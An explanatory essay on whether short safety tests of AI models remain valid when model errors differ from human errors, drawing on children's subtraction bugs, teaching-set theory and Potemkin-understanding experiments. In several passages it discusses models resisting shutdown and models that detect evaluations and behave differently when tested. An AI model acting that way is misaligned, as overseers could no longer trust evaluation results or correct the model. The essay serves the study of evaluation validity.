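# Whether short safety tests remain valid when AI errors differ from human errors

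## Why a few questions can show what a person understands

A safety evaluation is a test used to judge whether an AI model is safe to train further, use or release. Developers test their own models, and outside researchers and auditors sometimes test them too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes these evaluations as empirical assessments of whether a system has dangerous properties. The tester gives the model tasks and records what it does, without needing a theory of how the model works internally.

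*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides tests for extreme risks into two kinds. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do or assist something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer systems or giving usable instructions for a weapon. An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do with its abilities, such as whether it deceives people or resists being shut down. A worrying result might lead a developer to pause a training run or hold back a release. The paper also proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Releasing such a model would then require very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that it behaves as intended.

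With either kind of test, people can draw a broad conclusion from very few items (single questions or tasks). Suppose a tester places a model in twenty simulated offices, where it finds a memo saying it will be switched off that evening, and it never interferes with the shutdown. The developer would like to conclude that the model will not resist shutdown anywhere. Or suppose the tester gives a model ten programs with known security flaws and it exploits none. The developer might be tempted to conclude that the model could not help an attacker break into real systems.

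People routinely accept broad conclusions from short tests when the test-taker is human. A driving examiner, for example, spends less than an hour in the car with someone before licensing them to drive for decades.

### Chosen questions and patterned mistakes

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why a few questions can show whether a person understands a concept. In theory, a person could misunderstand a concept in an enormous number of ways, but only a few occur in practice. Their example is the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a poem or two will expose the mistake. Teachers don't need to check whether someone believes the pattern is 5-7-5 except in poems about frogs, because nobody believes that.

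Children's subtraction provides detailed evidence. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton borrowed the word "bug" from computer programming to describe systematic errors in arithmetic. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) describes the method. The researcher writes a correct procedure as a set of rules, then introduces a bug, which is a small change such as deleting one rule. If the child makes no careless slips, the altered procedure reproduces the child's answers digit for digit.

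An earlier report, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carried digit and forgot the units digit, so his answer to 2975 + 1828 was 3191. He had worked out this sum on scratch paper for a word problem, so the teacher saw only the wrong answer and decided that he had trouble with word problems as well. The researchers concluded that pupils are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

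Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. On 58 − 23 the child writes 35, which is correct, and a whole page of such sums would not reveal the faulty rule. On 63 − 29 the child takes 3 from 9 and 2 from 6 and writes 46, where the correct answer is 34. One 46 could be an accident, so the teacher also sets 305 − 117. The faulty rule gives 212, and the correct answer is 188. If the child writes 212, the child has twice given the one wrong answer, out of hundreds possible, that the rule produces. The teacher can stop there, and can even predict that the child will answer 446 instead of 354 on a new sum, 702 − 348.

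Which sums will do depends on which mistakes are possible. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes two more bugs. A child with Borrow-Across-Zero, on meeting a zero in the column to borrow from, goes on to the next digit and forgets to turn the zero into a nine. A child with Always-Borrow-Left borrows from the leftmost column wherever the need arose. Applying each procedure to the same sums gives these answers:

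| Procedure | 63 − 29 | 315 − 117 | 305 − 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 198 | 188 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 46 | 202 | 212 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | 34 | 198 | 98 |
| Always-Borrow-Left | 34 | 108 | 98 |

If these were the only ways to go wrong, 305 − 117 would be a complete test, since every faulty procedure fails it. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "keystone set" for a smallest set of questions on which everyone who misinterprets a concept makes at least one mistake. To find out which bug a child has, the teacher also needs 315 − 117. A child with Borrow-Across-Zero would pass a test made up of only the first two sums.

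### How short the list of mistakes is

All of this requires the list of possible mistakes to be short and nearly complete, and there is decent evidence that it is for subtraction. Burton wrote a program called Debuggy to search pupils' work for bugs, and VanLehn reports that data from thousands of pupils yielded 76. Similar studies found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers. Brown and VanLehn (1980) found in *Repair Theory* that only a small number of new bugs were still turning up after several thousand tests. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* drew on a separate set of more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds, and found that most of the wrong strategies came from simple changes to the correct rules, such as leaving one out or bringing one in from another kind of arithmetic.

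Seventy-six is a tiny number compared with the number of ways a procedure could in principle go wrong. VanLehn's explanation of Always-Borrow-Left, the error of always borrowing from the leftmost column, suggests why. The textbooks in his sample introduced borrowing with two-column sums only, where the next column to the left is also the leftmost. Pupils who generalise from these examples cannot tell which description matters, so when the two columns differ in a three-column sum, they get stuck and improvise. The same examples also fit the rule "always borrow from the tens column", yet VanLehn knew of no child who had followed it, and the experts he consulted expected never to see one. Pupils therefore seem to share habits of generalising from their lessons, as well as the lessons themselves.

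The evidence that children's errors fall into patterns is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of those patterns. Repair Theory, as Brown and VanLehn first stated it, generated only 21 of the 89 bugs then on their list, which they called a severe shortfall.

Teachers still use the patterns. According to Eedi's *What do 4 million students' responses tell us about mathematical understanding?*, the mathematics website's staff matched each of the 36,000 wrong options in 12,000 multiple-choice questions to a misconception that could lead a pupil to choose it. One misconception, taking the smallest number from the largest, appears among the options for mental subtraction, written subtraction, decimals, and even division in standard form. Choosing one of these options once is weaker evidence than writing 212, because a pupil who guesses among four options will often pick one that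 matches a misconception.

The human premise is also only approximately true, because bugs come and go, sometimes within one sitting. VanLehn reproduces the test sheet of a child who showed one bug on three problems, borrowed from the right place on the next two that raised the same difficulty, and then switched to another bug, Always-Borrow-Left, for seven more. He calls this bug migration. In his account, the gap in the child's knowledge remains, but the child's improvised way around it changes. A teacher who had set only the two middle problems would have passed the child.

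Birenbaum, Kelly and Tatsuoka (1992), in *Toward a Stable Diagnostic Representation of Students' Errors in Algebra*, also found that relatively many algebra bugs were unstable and that the stable ones tended to be rare. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, reported that the subtraction programs could not diagnose about half of the children. That figure overstates the problem for short tests. Brown and VanLehn point out that Debuggy gives no diagnosis to a child who switches between related bugs during a test, although such a child's errors still have a pattern. And a teacher can find out whether a child can subtract without naming the bug, as long as children with a faulty procedure usually fail some of the chosen sums. Setting each kind of sum several times removes much of the remaining risk, so a good short test for people is a little longer than the table above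 suggests.

### Validity

Whether a short test is good enough depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A conclusion drawn from a test score is valid to the degree that evidence supports it, so the same score can support one conclusion well and another badly. For example, correct answers to 63 − 29 and 315 − 117 are good evidence that a child does not simply take the smaller digit from the larger, but no evidence that the child can borrow across a zero.

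The same goes for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare AI models. GSM8K, for example, is a widely used collection of grade-school word problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people take the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

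Their main work, published in November 2025, was a systematic review of how well benchmark papers support such conclusions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model then screened out unsuitable papers, and 29 expert reviewers examined the rest and kept 445 benchmarks.

Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the total, often had contested definitions of targets such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

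The findings most relevant to short tests concern where the benchmarks got their items. Human exams and other existing sources supplied items to 38.2% of the benchmarks. Such exams reflect choices made for human candidates. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that uses easy numbers because candidates sit it without calculators. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took items only from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 7.0% relied on random sampling alone.

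These percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. When two reviewers separately coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it provides little direct evidence about the tests that developers run before releasing a model.

### Two different inferences

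A few answers can support a general conclusion in two different ways, and the subtraction example so far illustrates only one.

That one is the inference from known errors. The teacher picks 305 − 117 because all three bugs in the table give a wrong answer to it. This sum would miss another bug VanLehn describes, in which a child who meets two equal digits in a column writes that digit instead of a zero. A teacher who knows of this bug adds 34 − 14, which such a child would answer with 24. If a child gets both sums right, the teacher concludes something about all subtraction sums, including kinds that were not on the test. The teacher can draw such a broad conclusion because of what is known about children's errors. A pocket calculator with a fault that shows only when the top number ends in 6 would also get both sums right, but the teacher would learn nothing about the fault, since neither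 sum was chosen to catch it.

A tester can use a random sample of questions to predict a score without knowing how the test-taker thinks. If a teacher draws 100 sums at random from a workbook of 10,000 and a child gets 95 right, the teacher can expect the child to score around 95% on the rest. The same reasoning applies to the calculator and to AI models. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of exam questions can be expected to score 95% on another sample from the same source, whether or not it understands the subject. Statistical methods can estimate how precise the prediction is for a given sample size.

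The conclusion, however, is narrower. If one sum in twenty in the workbook requires borrowing across a zero, a child with Borrow-Across-Zero will get every sum of that kind wrong and still score about 95%. The estimate of the child's score can therefore be accurate even though the child cannot subtract. The estimate also doesn't apply to a different workbook. This is a serious limit for safety evaluations, because the tasks that testers write are seldom a random draw from the situations a model will encounter in use. Some models can also now distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific assessment.

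## The argument that validity depends on how the test-taker can go wrong

A test can support broader conclusions than a random sample does, but only if the tester knows which errors the test-taker can make. Mancoridis and colleagues formalized this dependence to ask whether exams written for people can show what a language model understands.

In this argument, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things, such as the rules that determine whether a poem is a haiku. Abraham Lincoln's birth in 1809 is a fact rather than a concept, because no general rule comes with it. The argument therefore covers tests of understanding but not tests of recall.

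Let X be the set of all pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as every poem someone might offer as a haiku. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0,1} that assigns 1 to each member of X that counts as valid and 0 to the rest. Exactly one interpretation, written f*, is correct. Someone who believes that haiku run 5-8-5 has a different f, which assigns 0 to every genuine haiku and 1 to poems with one syllable too many in the middle line.

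F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. Every member other than f* is a way for a person to misunderstand the concept. F_l is the corresponding set for language models.

A keystone set is a minimal set of instances S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. In the published version of the paper, Mancoridis and colleagues illustrate a case in which two questions together form a keystone set but neither is enough alone.

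A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on every question in a keystone set but differs from f* somewhere else. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. The paper states that keystone sets are valid tests of understanding in models if F_l = F_h. As a corollary, it states that if a model has potemkin understanding, keystone sets are invalid tests for models.

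### A case with twenty poems

Suppose that X contains only 20 poems and that people can hold only five interpretations, one correct and four wrong. Of the wrong ones, only the 5-8-5 rule comes from the paper. The table below shows the result of applying each interpretation to three of the poems.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5, about a pond | 5-7-5, about a bus | 6-5-6, about a pond |
|---|---|---|---|
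| Correct (5-7-5) | haiku | haiku | not a haiku |
| 5-8-5 | not a haiku | not a haiku | not a haiku |
| Three lines, 17 syllables in all | haiku | haiku | haiku |
| Any three-line poem | haiku | haiku | haiku |
| 5-7-5 and about nature | haiku | not a haiku | not a haiku |

Each wrong interpretation must differ from the correct one on at least one poem, since otherwise it would be the correct one. The tester can pick one such poem for each of the four wrong interpretations, so four questions are always enough. Here two are enough, because the poem about a bus exposes the people who believe in 5-8-5 and those who insist on nature, and the 6-5-6 poem exposes the other two groups.

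Now suppose that any interpretation is possible. With two possible verdicts on each of 20 poems, there are 2²⁰ interpretations, or 1,048,576. Correct answers on three poems leave 2¹⁷ of them, or 131,072, and all but one are wrong. On each of the 17 untested poems, half of the remaining interpretations give the wrong verdict. Even after 19 correct answers, two interpretations remain, and one of them is wrong about the last poem, so the test has to cover all 20 poems to rule out every wrong interpretation.

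### Teaching sets

Learning theorists had already studied the same structure as a problem about teaching. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how many labelled examples a helpful teacher must show before only the intended concept, out of a given class, fits them all. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) calls such a collection of examples a teaching set. If the class is F_h, a keystone set is a minimal teaching set for f*. The only difference is that the tester asks for the labels instead of supplying them.

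Goldman and Kearns give the bound on test length used above, which is at most one example for each wrong concept. They also show that finding the shortest teaching set is equivalent to the well-known minimum set cover problem. Each question "covers" the misunderstandings it exposes, and the tester wants the fewest questions that cover them all. The tester needs a list of misunderstandings to start choosing those questions.

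A short list of possible misunderstandings can still require a long test. Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which one concept accepts every instance, and each of the others accepts every instance but one. With 20 instances, the class has only 21 concepts out of about a million possible. Yet each question rules out just one wrong concept, so a tester who wants to confirm the concept that accepts everything has to ask all 20. In the toy case, by contrast, a single question about the bus poem would rule out all 524,288 interpretations that are wrong about it. So the number of possible misunderstandings matters less than whether they lead to wrong answers on the same questions.

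*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* includes a mirror image of the 21 concepts that is closer to a safety evaluation. One concept accepts none of *m* instances, and each of the others accepts exactly one. Let the instances be situations in which a model could resist being shut down, and let a concept be the set of situations in which it does. A model that never resists is the concept that accepts nothing. If a model might resist in any single situation, *m* − 1 clean results do not rule out resistance in the remaining one, although a single act of resistance would prove that the model is not one that never resists. Mancoridis and colleagues write about understanding rather than conduct, so this goes beyond their use of the argument, but the logic is the same.

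Dangerous-capability evaluations fit the argument less well because failure is the reassuring result. One wrong answer proves that f differs from f*, for a person or a model. But someone with a wrong interpretation can still be right in most cases, just as someone who identifies haiku by their 17 syllables is right about every true haiku. A few failures on a keystone set therefore give no reason to conclude that a model could not do harm elsewhere.

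### People who pass without understanding

Set out in steps, the argument against using human exams on models runs as follows:

1. People can misunderstand a concept in only a few, patterned ways.
2. Exam writers choose questions that expose all of these misunderstandings.
3. So a person who answers the questions correctly understands the concept.
4. Models can misunderstand the concept in ways that people cannot.
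5. Some of those misunderstandings would still produce correct answers on the exam.
6. So a model's correct answers do not show that it understands.

One objection to the claims about people is that many people pass exams by rote. According to *An Overview of Relevant Education Research*, Eric Mazur, a physics professor at Harvard, put two problems about electric circuits on a 1991 midterm. One was a standard textbook calculation. The other, which needed no calculation, asked what happens to three light bulbs and the current when someone closes a switch. Most physics teachers would call the bulb problem easier. Students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the calculation and 4.9 on the bulb problem, and 39% did substantially worse on the bulb problem. Many of those students got full marks for the calculation and two points or fewer for the bulb problem.

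The same chapter describes a Berkeley student, identified as Liza, who earned a B+ in introductory physics by looking for formulas that contained the right variables. When the researcher David Hammer asked her why the acceleration in circular motion points inward, she replied that the lecturer had said it did.

By definition, nobody can answer a keystone set correctly and still misunderstand, so a defender of the argument can fairly reply that Mazur's calculation was not a keystone question. But calling a set of questions a keystone set is then a claim about people that someone has to check, and an exam's reputation can't substitute for checking.

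This evidence gives more support to the claim that human errors are patterned. Among Mazur's students, 40% got the same one part of the bulb problem right and the other four wrong. Mazur attributes this to a single belief, that closing the switch does not change the current through the battery. So the students did share a misunderstanding, which a well-chosen question revealed after a harder one had not.

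Definitions look like especially poor keystone questions. *Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics* (Tall and Vinner, 1981) distinguishes the definition a person can state from the person's concept image, which is everything else they associate with the concept. Tall and Vinner point out that a student may learn to recite the right definition of a mathematical function while thinking of functions only as formulas. In one of their examples, 22 final-year university students had to say whether a statement about limits was true. Twenty-one said it was and refused to change their minds when pressed, although the definition they had worked with for two years shows that it is false.

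Being able to consult a definition may not prevent errors either. Barbara Edwards and Michael Ward interviewed eight students of abstract algebra in a study that Asghari (2026) reviews in *Surprises from mathematics education research*. The students could read the definitions throughout. When they met a new way of multiplying sets, they replaced it with something familiar, either the school rule for multiplying out brackets or the union of two sets. These errors were patterned too, but a student who could read out the definition perfectly might still have made them. This matters for the experiments by Mancoridis and colleagues, who used definitions as keystone questions and did not give the same tasks to a comparison group of people.

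People are not always consistent, either. Tall and Vinner asked 36 new university students for the limit of 1 + 9/10 + 9/100 + … and, separately, whether 0.999… equals 1. Fourteen contradicted themselves by saying that the limit was 2 but that 0.999… was less than 1. On a later test, 13 of the 14 made 0.999… equal to 1 when they had to write it as a fraction. Like the children who switched between subtraction bugs in one sitting, these students gave answers that depended on how the question came up, so no single function f describes what they believed.

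The claim about people therefore holds only in a weaker form. Short tests work for people when somebody has studied the errors they make, chosen questions to catch those errors, and asked them in more than one way.

### Which model errors matter

The condition F_l = F_h is stronger than the argument needs. If models had some of people's misunderstandings and no others, so that F_l lay inside F_h, a keystone set made for people would also work for models. The set would even catch some misunderstandings that no person has. For example, no human believes that a 5-7-5 poem is a haiku unless it mentions a bus, but the bus poem in the toy case would expose a model that did. However, a model that accepts 5-7-5 poems unless they mention a frog would answer both keystone questions correctly and still misjudge every haiku that mentions a frog.

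A tester needs every wrong interpretation in F_l to give a wrong answer to at least one question in S. The paper's abstract goes further than its formal result. It says that the exams are valid *only* if models misunderstand in ways that mirror people's misunderstandings, whereas the result is that they are valid *if* the two sets are equal. Evidence that models make strange errors therefore discredits a test only if those errors occur in models that pass it.

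Another problem is that the paper defines F_l as the interpretations open to "any possible" language model. Someone could deliberately train a model to reject haiku about frogs, or about nearly anything else, so on a literal reading F_l is enormous and every short test fails. A person could also agree to misjudge frog poems for money, but people don't reject school exams for that reason. A developer wants to know which misunderstandings are likely in a model trained in a particular way.

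Counting possible interpretations doesn't measure this, because it treats them all as equally likely. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) makes this assumption explicit by describing the classic theory of teaching sets as the special case in which every concept that fits the examples has the same probability. On that assumption, a test-taker who has judged three of the 20 poems correctly has one chance in 131,072 of holding the correct interpretation. That figure is implausible for a model that has read thousands of haiku and many explanations of them, because such a model is far more likely to hold the 5-7-5 rule than an arbitrary list of 20 verdicts.

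If some interpretations are more probable than others, the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on those probabilities. Let c be the probability, before the test, that the test-taker has the correct interpretation, and w the probability that it has a wrong one that would pass. After a pass, the probability that the test-taker understands is c / (c + w). Suppose that half of all people understand haiku, 49% have a misunderstanding that the test catches, and 1% have one that it misses. A pass then raises the probability that a person understands from 50% to 98%. If the corresponding figures for models are 50%, 30% and 20%, a pass on the same test raises the probability from 50% to only 71%.

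These figures are only an illustration, but they show why a plain verdict of "valid" or "invalid" is inadequate. One model with potemkin understanding is enough to show that passing the questions does not guarantee understanding. How much evidence a pass provides depends on how common such models are, which cannot be determined from one example.

### Answers that vary between runs

An interpretation gives each instance one fixed verdict, but a language model's answer to the same instance often varies substantially from run to run, even at a low temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the output). *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) warns that one correct output does not ensure that the next will be correct.

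A better description would replace the 0 or 1 with a probability of answering correctly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each of the two keystone questions right, independently. It will pass the two-question test 81% of the time, though it is unreliable on both questions. If the tester runs the test ten times, the model has only a 12% chance of passing every time. Repeated rollouts (independent runs on the same prompt) would therefore expose most models of this kind. They would not expose the model with the rule about frogs, which answers both questions correctly every time.

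The result can also depend on how the tester asks. Mancoridis and colleagues leave open the method for turning a model's output into a 0 or a 1, and suggest that a tester might instruct the model to return one or the other. But a model that sorts poems correctly might still write bad haiku, and its interpretation would then depend on which task the tester chose. The paper recognises that a model could have conflicting notions of the same concept, rather than a slightly wrong understanding that it applies consistently. If its notions conflict, there is no single f to compare with f*, and the definition of potemkin understanding does not strictly apply.

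The argument can still work after this repair, but it needs a more demanding premise. The tester has to know that a test-taker who is reliably right on S will be reliably right elsewhere, instead of knowing that nobody can be right on S and wrong elsewhere.

Perfect agreement with f* may also be more than a tester wants. Goldman and Kearns mention related work by Romanik and Smith, who looked for finite sets of test points that show an object is close to a target, in a probabilistic sense, but not necessarily identical to it. This weaker standard is enough for a haiku checker, which can misjudge an occasional poem without much harm. A test for sabotage could use it only if the definition of "close" ruled out catastrophic errors.

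### What random sampling keeps

None of these doubts affects the inference from random sampling, which holds with or without potemkins, as Mancoridis and colleagues concede. People have long interpreted the results of simpler machine-learning systems this way. When a program classifies X-rays well, they expect it to do well on similar X-rays, without assuming that it understands vision.

If the test-taker could misjudge any combination of the 20 poems, the tester could ask about ten drawn at random. A test-taker that misjudges five of the 20 has a 1.6% chance of getting all ten right, whichever five they are, but one that misjudges only one poem has a 50% chance. Random sampling is therefore good at excluding frequent errors, while a keystone set can exclude even a misunderstanding that shows up on only one poem, provided the tester knew to look for it.

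Success on a keystone set also carries over to tasks unlike the exam, but only if there are no potemkins. Mancoridis and colleagues add that these other tasks are usually the ones people care about.

### Three ways in which model errors can differ

To decide what to do next, a tester needs to know how F_l differs from F_h, not just that it does. The answer may vary by model and by subject.

Models may have only a few misunderstandings, but different ones from people's. Suppose that models never treat 5-8-5 as the haiku pattern, but many of them reject haiku about frogs. A test written for people would need one extra question to catch this error. Testers could catalogue model errors, as Burton and VanLehn did for subtraction, and then write keystone sets for models that might be as short as those for people.

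Most of the work would go into compiling the catalogue of errors, which might go out of date. A teacher can expect next year's pupils to make much the same mistakes as this year's, but a developer who changes the training method has less reason to expect this of the next model. Somebody would have to keep checking that the catalogue was still nearly complete, because the validity of a short test would depend on the latest check.

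A model's errors may be **scattered**, with no pattern that a tester could anticipate. For example, it might misjudge one poem about a bus and another about a heron, with nothing connecting the two. This resembles Goldman and Kearns's 21 concepts, where each question tests for only one possible mistake. Choosing questions skillfully then helps little, so the tester has to sample many questions at random from a source as close as possible to the model's real work, and run several rollouts of each.

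The result would be an estimated error rate, with no claim about understanding. Whether that is enough depends on the use. One wrong answer in a thousand may be acceptable in a program that helps with homework. But at the same rate, a model that takes thousands of actions a day on a company's computers would do something destructive several times a day, and a test of a few dozen tasks would probably not detect any of these errors.

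A model may behave well when something in the prompt suggests a test and differently when nothing does. To capture this in the framework, each instance must include the setting as well as the poem, so 20 poems in an exam and the same 20 in ordinary use make 40 instances. A model that judges every poem correctly in the exam has answered only half of them. If any interpretation is possible, 2²⁰ candidates remain, as many as in the toy case before the tester asked anything. More exam questions will not reduce that number, whether the tester chooses them carefully or at random, because none of them covers ordinary use.

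People do this as well. When Mazur gave his class a simple test of physical concepts, a student asked whether she should answer as he had taught her or as she usually thought about such things, according to Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques*. Similarly, a learner driver who keeps to the speed limit beside the examiner may not do so a week later, so the driving test is much better evidence that someone can drive safely than that they will. Alignment evaluations are also tests of conduct, and for such tests a few well-chosen questions were never very convincing, even with people.

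A tester who suspects such cues can try to remove them so that the test looks like ordinary use. If the cues remain, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as records of the model's real work or a study of its internal workings. Even without the cues, the model may make errors unlike a person's, and the tester still has to find out whether those errors are few or scattered.

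## Experiments on models that explain a concept and then misapply it

After making their formal argument, Mancoridis and colleagues ran experiments to measure how often models answer a keystone question correctly and then misapply the concept. They used definitions as the keystone questions because they trusted that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haiku.

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each one. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them.

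Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to apply that concept in three tasks. In classification, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it had to write an instance that met extra conditions, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

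GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then gave 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. It also described the 5-7-5 pattern of a haiku, then completed the opening line "___ man" with "Old", giving the line two syllables instead of five.

### How large the error rates were

The paper's "potemkin rate" is based on the share of questions a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing on yes-or-no questions, which is wrong half the time, scores 1. The models misjudged a little over a quarter of the classification examples, so the higher rate does not mean they made more errors on that task.

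Critics have complained that the doubling inflates the results, but the note to the table applies it only to classification, so halving the generation and editing rates would be a mistake. The counts confirm this. GPT-4o produced at most one scored example for each of the nine game theory concepts, and its failure rate on them was 0.78, or seven wrong out of nine. If that figure were doubled, the true rate would be 0.39, which no whole number of errors in nine or fewer answers can produce. The models therefore failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks.

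The main table in the proceedings version of the paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the rates for the seven models average 0.55. Its appendix and the preprint both give 0.55, so 0.44 is probably a mistake.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. This table shows the lowest and highest shares of wrong answers among the seven models, with the doubling removed:

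| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 20–33% | 17–67% | 25–58% |
| Game theory | 9–27% | 22–100% | 31–51% |
| Psychological biases | 31–41% | 0–27% | 0–64% |

Some of these errors may not be misunderstandings of the concept. In the generation task, a model could fail by breaking one of the extra conditions. One condition for symmetric games, as printed in the paper, requires every payoff to be different across both players, which is impossible because each player's payoffs in a symmetric game mirror the other's. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edited examples.

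The material on psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, a source critics found unorthodox. Real posts are a reasonable test of whether a model can recognise a bias, but people can disagree about whether a stranger's complaint shows "naive cynicism". Three psychologists judged each post for each bias, and their majority view was used as the correct answer. The models' classification error rate was highest in this subject, and some of those errors may be disagreements with a debatable label.

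The most serious objection is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. To address the worry that people might fail them too, Mancoridis and colleagues present a set of mistakes that they believe a person who understood the concept would not make. But they chose those examples to make that point, so the examples cannot show how common such mistakes are. The students who could recite the definition of a limit and still misapply it suggest that the human error rate would not be zero. It may well be much lower than 40%, but the experiment did not measure it.

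### Adding questions to the definition

A definition alone is a weak keystone set, as the researchers acknowledge, so they simulated a stricter test that also required up to four correct classifications. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then got ten more classifications right. Models met this standard in 19% of cases when only a correct definition was required, and in 40% when four correct classifications were required as well.

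The paper calls this gain modest, but the proportion more than doubled. The starting figure was also higher than the roughly 4% of cases in which a model would get ten questions in a row right if it had the same 27% chance of error on each. Some of the difference arises because the simulation left out models that did no better than chance. Even so, the errors appear to cluster, with models handling some concepts reliably and others badly. Four extra questions help to tell these concepts apart, but a tester who relied on them would still be wrong more often than right.

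### Models that contradict themselves

To find out whether models hold stable but wrong interpretations or conflicting ones, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model one of its own examples and asked whether it was an instance of the concept.

The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, a rate the paper again doubles and reports as 0.22. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. In game theory, Claude did slightly worse than chance.

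Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They contradicted themselves in about 4% of cases on average, compared with 15% for the other six. o3-mini had the lowest rate of the three, at 1%. Much of the difference between the groups comes from the high rates of GPT-4o and Claude, since several other non-reasoning models also scored low. The scores in the preprint and the proceedings differ by at most 0.01, which doesn't affect these comparisons.

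A more consistent model is not necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, contradicted itself less often than the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, but the two failed the generation tasks about equally often, and R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks while V3 failed 36%. Consistent errors are easier to test for, because a well-chosen question can catch a stable misunderstanding every time. However, a low rate of self-contradiction is only weak evidence of stability, since a model can also achieve it by writing very simple examples that are easy to recognise.

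### The automated "lower bound"

Another method needed no human marking. It used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. It also had to write a subtly wrong version of each answer and grade that. Every unexpected grade counted as a potemkin. The reported rate was 0.62, which is double the actual share of unexpected grades, about 31%.

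The paper describes this as a lower bound. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grading was wrong, and both supposedly show misunderstanding. The count leaves out errors the grader misses, so the true rate could only be higher.

This works as a bound on how often something goes wrong, but not on how often models hold a wrong interpretation. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time, grades correctly 90% of the time, and makes its errors at random. It will reject 18% of its own answers without any fixed misunderstanding. Leniency can also look like misunderstanding, because a grader that approves everything will accept all the sabotaged answers and score 1 on the doubled scale. The two tests probably don't measure the same lack of understanding, since Gemini 2.0 had the highest rate of the nine models, 0.86, but seldom contradicted itself about its own examples,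 while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.36, and was among the most self-contradictory.

### Five uses of one rule

A more recent experiment, reported in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), avoids several of these problems. It used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Nobody can look up a definition of the rule, and a computer program can check almost any answer.

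In September 2026 they reported results for five models on 400 puzzles. As well as the standard task, each model had to use the rule in five other ways, each in a fresh conversation:

- write a Python program that carries out the rule, which the researchers ran on hundreds of grids
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule, with all five judgements correct
- make up a new pair that follows it
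- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

They ran everything twice. The last column below shows how often a model would pass all five if success at one use made success at another no more likely:

| Model | Standard task | All five uses | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
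| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

The drop of 25 to 52 percentage points between the first two columns overstates the inconsistency. A model that succeeds 85% of the time at each of five tasks would pass all five only 44% of the time if its failures were independent. Every model did 7 to 18 points better than independent failures would predict, as one would expect when some puzzles are easy or hard in every form.

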